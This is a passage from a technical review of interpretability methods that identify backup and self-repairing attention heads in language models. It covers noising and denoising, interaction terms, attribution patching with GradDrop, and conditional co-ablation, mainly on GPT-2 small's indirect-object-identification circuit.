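| 8.6 | S-inhibition | +1.21 | −0.02 | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +1.08 | +0.02 | +1.06 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | −1.61 | +0.37 |

Name mover 9.9 ranks only 12th of 144 heads under noising, and name mover 9.6 ranks 142nd because replacing its output improved the model's performance. Denoising puts the three name movers in the top three places, but eight of the nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads drop out of the top 26. Those heads signal that a name is repeated, and the S-inhibition heads use that signal. Inserting the signal from one head into a prompt with no repetition has almost no effect. A researcher who used only one of the two measures would leave out either the heads that write the answer or the heads that identify which name it is.

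These figures are averages, and a head's average can be a poor guide to any one prompt. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompts was larger than the effect's average size.

A positive interaction doesn't always indicate an AND gate, either. The negative name movers have a positive interaction because they do less harm in the original run than their values do when inserted into the altered prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to other heads that partly oppose them. The S-inhibition heads instead increase the harm. Without head 8.6, the harm done by negative name mover 10.7 in the original run fell from 1.25 to 0.62.

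### Adding up over groups

Single scores become less reliable still when a researcher uses them to predict what removing several components will do. Let Y(∅) be the output of the intact model, and Y(C) its output when a set C of components takes its values from the altered prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = (sum of the single noising effects) + (sum of the cross-interactions of every group of two or more components in C).

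For two components, the cross-interaction is

Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅).

The cross-interaction is positive if removing both heads does more damage than the separate removals combined. The sign convention is confusing because redundancy gives each head a negative interaction with the rest of the model but gives the pair a positive cross-interaction. In the first system, the cross-interaction is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1, and the loss of 1 when both heads are removed breaks down into 0 + 0 + 1. The second system gives the same numbers because the cross-interaction is calculated entirely from the knockout table.

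On the greater-than task, ablating MLP layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the model's preference for valid years by 0.374, and ablating MLP layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both layers lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

Three components form three pairs and one triple, and the number of groups roughly doubles with each additional component. The interaction terms can also be large and negative. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads caused the smaller loss on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so the interaction between the two sets was −2.52. The outside heads helped the right name when the circuit was intact, but removing them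 when the circuit was ablated raised the logit difference by 1.08.

This may be partly because replacing every head's output comes close to running the model on the altered prompt, so the outputs are consistent with one another. Replacing only 26 mixes outputs from two different prompts, and some of the 4.75 could come from that mismatch rather than from the lost information. Either way, the damage from removing a circuit is not a portion of the damage from removing everything.

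The cross-interactions also divide the backup heads that Wang and colleagues named. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 resemble name movers and have negative interactions. Ablating the three name movers together changed the noising effect of each of these backup heads by less than 0.02, so their negative interactions are weak evidence that they take over when the name movers fail. Their positive pure indirect effects show that the values they write in the intact run already favour the right name. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 come closer to preemption. When the name movers were ablated, the effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of 11.2 rose from −0.36 to +0.24, although the interaction of 11.2 with the rest of the model was almost exactly zero. No score for 11.2 in the otherwise intact model would have identified it as a backup.

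## Removing components together: experiments that look for backups

Head 11.2 shows up as a backup only after the name movers are removed. A researcher who didn't know which heads to remove first would have to try combinations, and there are too many. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Wang and colleagues named eight backups, and there are about 3 trillion ways to choose eight heads from the 141 left after removing the three name movers.

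Researchers test only a small selection of the possible sets of components, and one option is to pick them at random. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe a method that replaces the values of a random set of components, including each with probability p, and repeats this many times. A component's estimated effect is the average result for the sets that include it minus the average for those that don't. If the effects of components add up, this equals the effect of removing the component alone. If pairs of components interact, the estimate also includes p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others.

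The extra term, which Kramár and colleagues treat as an error, carries information about redundancy. Suppose either of two heads is enough for the answer, so the score falls by 1 only if both are removed. Removing one head alone has no effect. With p = 0.5, the random-set estimate for each head is a drop of 0.5, because half of the sets that include it also include the other. With three interchangeable heads, the estimate shrinks to 0.25. Replacing half of a real model's components would probably ruin its output, so p has to be small, which also makes the signal of redundancy weak.

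### Gradients and cancelling effects

Even single removals are expensive when the components are small. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion neuron values to replace, one for each neuron at each position. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all these effects together:

estimated effect = (value on the altered prompt − value on the original prompt) × gradient.

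Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients, are enough for every component.

The gradient-based estimate can miss an important component if the component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as they do when later layers compensate. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, as −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

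Kramár and colleagues' correction, GradDrop, blocks one layer at a time. They set the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to holding the output at its ordinary value, and estimate every component's effect again. With L layers,

corrected estimate = (sum of the absolute values of the L estimates) / (L − 1).

Suppose the component above is in the first of five layers and all of its indirect effect passes through the third. Blocking the first layer gives 0, because it blocks the component itself. Blocking the third gives 1.0, and blocking any of the others still gives 0.01. The corrected estimate is 1.03/4, or about 0.26. This is larger than the true total effect of 0.1, but the component no longer drops out of the ranking.

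In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, GradDrop corrected three large misses among the neurons. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop's benefit shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation varied from prompt to prompt.

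GradDrop reduces errors in estimating a component's total effect, but self-repair makes the total effect itself small. Kramár and colleagues verify the top-ranked components by replacing their values, so a component can still look unimportant at that stage if later layers compensate for its loss. They acknowledge this problem and expect GradDrop to reduce it only to some degree. The method also relies on the intact model's gradients, which are zero for a backup that has no influence until another component fails.

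### Scoring heads with and without the name movers

Gong and colleagues avoid this limit by removing a known set of components first. Their method, conditional co-ablation, needs a primary set supplied by the researcher, such as the three name movers. It then scores each remaining head by how much its removal matters with and without that set:

1. Run the intact model and record every token's logit and probability.
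2. Remove one candidate head and record how much each logit changes.
3. Restore that head, remove the primary set, and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove the candidate too, and record how much each logit changes from step 3.
5. Convert the changes in steps 2 and 4 into two sizes, and subtract the first from the second.

Let v_i be the change in token i's logit and p_i the token's probability in the intact model. The size is

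E = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p_i v_i,

averaged over the prompts. This is the variance of the changes, weighted by probability. It ignores a change that raises all logits equally.

Suppose only "Mary" and "John" are possible, each with a probability of 0.5. Removing a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.2 when the name movers are present, so E = 0.01, and by 1.0 when they are gone, so E = 0.25. The head's score is the difference, 0.24. A head that lowers the logit by 1.0 in both cases scores 0, however important it is. With 141 candidates, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the intact run. The score combines the candidate's interactions of every order with the primary set.

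Because the score squares each head's effect, it doesn't show whether the head helps or harms the right answer, and it gives more weight to increases in heads that already had a large effect. In the example, a head whose effect grows from 1.0 to 1.2 gains 0.11, whereas one whose effect grows from 0 to 0.6 gains only 0.09.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some measurements on the intact model can't identify a dormant backup. Their example is essentially the preemption system a + b(1 − a), with an added head n whose output nothing reads. All three heads have the value 1, so the factor 1 − a is zero while a is present. Heads b and n then have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, and any score calculated from those three quantities rates them equally. Once a is removed, removing b changes the output, but removing n still does not.

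### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the score on 96 IOI prompts, with four random selections of prompts. The correct answers were the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had named. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. There are 8 × 133 = 1,064 such pairs, so a value of 0.941 means that about 1,000 are in the right order.

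| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Gradient estimate with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the GradDrop estimate | 0.938 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Effect after the name movers' removal divided by effect before | 0.984 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since even the gradient method nearly matches conditional co-ablation once it measures growth. The ratio in the last row did better still, probably because it doesn't favour heads that were already influential. Gong and colleagues keep the difference as their standard score because it can be interpreted exactly in terms of interactions and avoids dividing by very small numbers.

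Only 8 of the 141 heads are known backups, so a high ROC-AUC can coexist with many errors at the top of the list. The method's top eight heads included four of the known backups, and its top twenty included six. For every known backup, less than 1% of the measured effect lay along the difference between the two names, so the score mostly reflects changes to other words.

Two other measurements of the intact model did better than 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attended to the right name gave 0.96. Neither measurement is among the three quantities in the proof. The second requires knowing what a name mover does, which a researcher studying a new circuit may not know.

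The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had chosen their eight backups by what the heads did after a knockout. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model alone. They selected heads that attend to the right name and copy names, then kept the five that contributed little. Three were known backups, and the other two were heads 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation scored 0.444. Head 11.6 also responded to the name movers in separate experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, which is further evidence that the original list was incomplete.

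### Where the lost contribution went

The following figures are direct contributions to the logit difference, averaged over the prompts.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The heads' contributions don't add up to the last row because other parts of the model contribute too.) The backups' contribution tripled, as Gong and colleagues emphasise, rising by 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, going from opposing the right name to supporting it. Those 133 include the two negative name movers, so weaker suppression probably accounts for part of the 1.17. An explanation of the repair based only on the eight backups therefore leaves out about half of the change among the heads.

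The drop from 2.57 to 2.29 is 11%, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues found when they removed the same three heads. Gong and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, whereas Wang and colleagues replaced them with averages over altered prompts. Zeroing also removes the part of the output that is the same on every prompt. Gong and colleagues also used one sentence template instead of 15. Their intact logit difference was lower, so the same loss is a larger percentage. The loss of about 0.18 that Wang and colleagues found would be 7% of 2.57. In another experiment by Gong and colleagues, the same removal lowered the logit difference from 2.58 to 2.36, or 9%. These results don't show how much each difference in method matters, but in both studies, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by far less than their direct contribution.

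### Is the result specific to the name movers?

Removing any three heads disturbs the model, and that alone might make other heads matter more. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most like the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the score ranked the known backups at only 0.40 on average, worse than chance.

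The researcher doesn't need to know the whole primary set, since removing a single name mover already gave 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out name movers. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the figure to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

Rescaling by normalisation doesn't explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues held every normalisation divisor at its value in the intact model, the figure rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The known backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the average score of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero because rescaling had been inflating their scores.

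### Freezing the heads that respond

Removing a head can have a larger effect after the name movers are gone even if the head's output hasn't changed, because later components may respond differently to the same output. If the scores of heads 9.0 and 9.7 grow, this must be the reason, since neither head can receive anything from the name movers. To test whether changes in the heads' own outputs contribute to the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held eight selected heads at the outputs they had in the intact run. Any further loss means the changes in those outputs were helping.

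| Heads held at their intact outputs | Known backups among them | Further loss in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Known backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 |
| Top eight by GradDrop on the intact model | 0 | 1.36 |
| Top eight by similarity to the name movers' activity | 3 | 1.97 |
| Random heads | 0.25 on average | 0.27 |

Freezing shows that the eight heads selected by conditional co-ablation carried part of the repair, but not that they were the right eight, because freezing a set with no known backups caused a larger loss. Gong and colleagues accept this and treat freezing as a test of whether a set matters, not of whether it is the missing part of the circuit. One likely reason for the larger losses is that freezing also affects heads that oppose the right answer. A negative name mover frozen at its intact output keeps suppressing "Mary" at full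 strength, which lowers the logit difference. Freezing a set chosen by growth in direct contribution, which repeatedly included the negative head 10.7, caused a loss of 1.62.

The known backups' loss of 0.57 is only about half of their 1.11 rise in direct contribution. Part of that rise may come from normalisation, which freezing a head's output doesn't undo. Other heads can also compensate for the frozen backups, so the 0.57 may understate the backups' effect.

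Two other tests compare the selected heads with the missing part of the circuit. Gong and colleagues first measured how much the circuit and the whole model differed in their response to losing the name movers. Adding the eight selected heads to the circuit reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. But adding eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, even though only one of them was a known backup.

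Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers together with the selected heads and compared the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. On a typical prompt, the two logit differences were 0.99 apart, against 1.24 for random heads. That gap is large for a model whose intact logit difference is 2.57, and not much smaller than the gap for random heads, though they call it a close match. The match was clearer in the next-word probabilities, where the divergence was 0.17, against 0.47 for random heads.

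### Beyond the IOI backups

No other circuit has a comparable list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues froze heads to create a reference for judging backup searches. They removed a primary set of heads, froze one other head at a time, and took the further loss as that head's share of the repair. They did this in GPT-2 small for the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the induction heads and the duplicate token heads, using three kinds of prompt for each group.

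The ranking by conditional co-ablation agreed weakly with the ranking by repair in 11 of the 12 tests. The mean rank correlation was 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and even for the name movers it was only 0.204. The method is therefore a poor guide to how much repair each head does.

The test on eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, used repeated sequences of random tokens. Gong and colleagues removed each model's four strongest induction heads, which help to continue such a sequence, and then ten more heads chosen by the score. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four heads plus ten random ones. GradDrop on the intact model did about as well, averaging 6.86 times the damage of the random baseline, compared with 6.70 for the score. In three of the eight models, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the ten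 chosen by the score.

These results show that the method finds heads that matter for the task in several models, but not that those heads were dormant. The measure counts the total damage, including any that removing the same heads from the intact model would have caused.

### More damage together than apart

Comparing the effect of joint removal with the sum of single-removal effects gives clearer evidence of redundancy. On the IOI prompts, removing the eleven name movers and backups one at a time lowered the logit difference by a total of 0.67, while removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice as much. Gong and colleagues found that the joint and summed losses were about equal for random sets of eleven heads. About half of the original logit difference remained after the joint removal of the name movers and backups, so these heads are not the model's only source of the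 answer.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports a much larger mismatch in small transformers trained to sort numbers. The models had four layers with four heads each and trained on sequences of three to seven numbers. Ye tested them on longer sequences, where they were 64% to 78% accurate. The paper uses the term "gradient bloats" for components that ranked much higher by gradient than by the damage their removal caused. Removing one bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average across ten models, while removing all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points.

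Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that single ablations predict. But 14 is the joint loss divided by the average loss from one component, not by the sum of the single losses, so five components with purely additive effects would score 5. Ye classified 35 attention heads as bloats across the ten models, an average of 3.5 per model. If those heads made up the sets, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that sum.

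That is still a large excess, though it varied from model to model. In one model, single removals did not lower accuracy on average, but joint removal lowered it by 73 points, to zero. In another, single removals lowered accuracy by an average of 9 points and joint removal lowered it by 14, which is less than the 18 points that two average single losses would add up to.

Ye concludes that the bloats compensate for one another. The accuracy measure could also explain this result, because it counts an answer as right only if the whole sequence is correct. Suppose the right number's logit is 3 higher than the next highest, and each of four components contributes 1 to that gap. Removing any one or two changes no answer, and removing all four makes every answer wrong, even though their effects on the logits add up exactly and nothing compensates. The way the components were selected also ensured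 that removing any one of them would look harmless. Comparing them with random sets of the same size, as Gong and colleagues did, would help to separate redundancy from these effects.

### Waking up or ceasing to oppose

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that become active when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent backup is the release of a coupling that was already active in the intact model. These descriptions differ on whether the response is sudden and on what the heads were doing before the removal.

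Graded removal can answer the first question, and both groups' results favour a gradual response. Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers' outputs down to zero in four equal steps. The backups' output grew to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150 times its size in the intact run. These increases are almost equal, so the response doesn't depend on crossing a threshold. The backups also already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference, so "dormant" is too strong a word for them.

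Judged by their direct contributions in the intact model, the known backups as a group were already helping the answer, while the other 133 heads as a group were opposing it. The end of that opposition could account for at most 0.77 of the total rise of 2.28 among the heads, although group totals can hide larger movements in both directions. On these prompts, then, each account describes only part of the repair.

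Freezing the backups and the negative heads separately can help show how much of the repair comes from each. The published comparison froze the backups as a group but did not freeze the negative heads alone. Even with both results, the two losses need not add up to the total, because each group can respond while the other is frozen.

The two studies disagree about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. Their intervention changes only the part of the name movers' output that differs between the two names and leaves the shared part alone, whereas zeroing removes both. If the shared part is what inhibits head 10.6, only zeroing would release the head. This would fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that most of the inhibiting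 signal lies outside the part that raises the score of "Mary", but neither study tested this explanation. Ahmad and colleagues also report that all ten later heads, including 10.6, have reliable slopes under a different choice of reference run, so their result for 10.6 may depend on the method.

As with overdetermination and preemption, a joint knockout can't show what the heads were doing in the intact run. The excess damage from removing name movers and backups together shows only that each group can partly compensate for the loss of the other. Removing each group separately doesn't reveal their original roles either. The logit difference fell by 0.28 without the name movers and by 0.30 without the backups, although the name movers contributed more than four times as much as the backups in the intact run.
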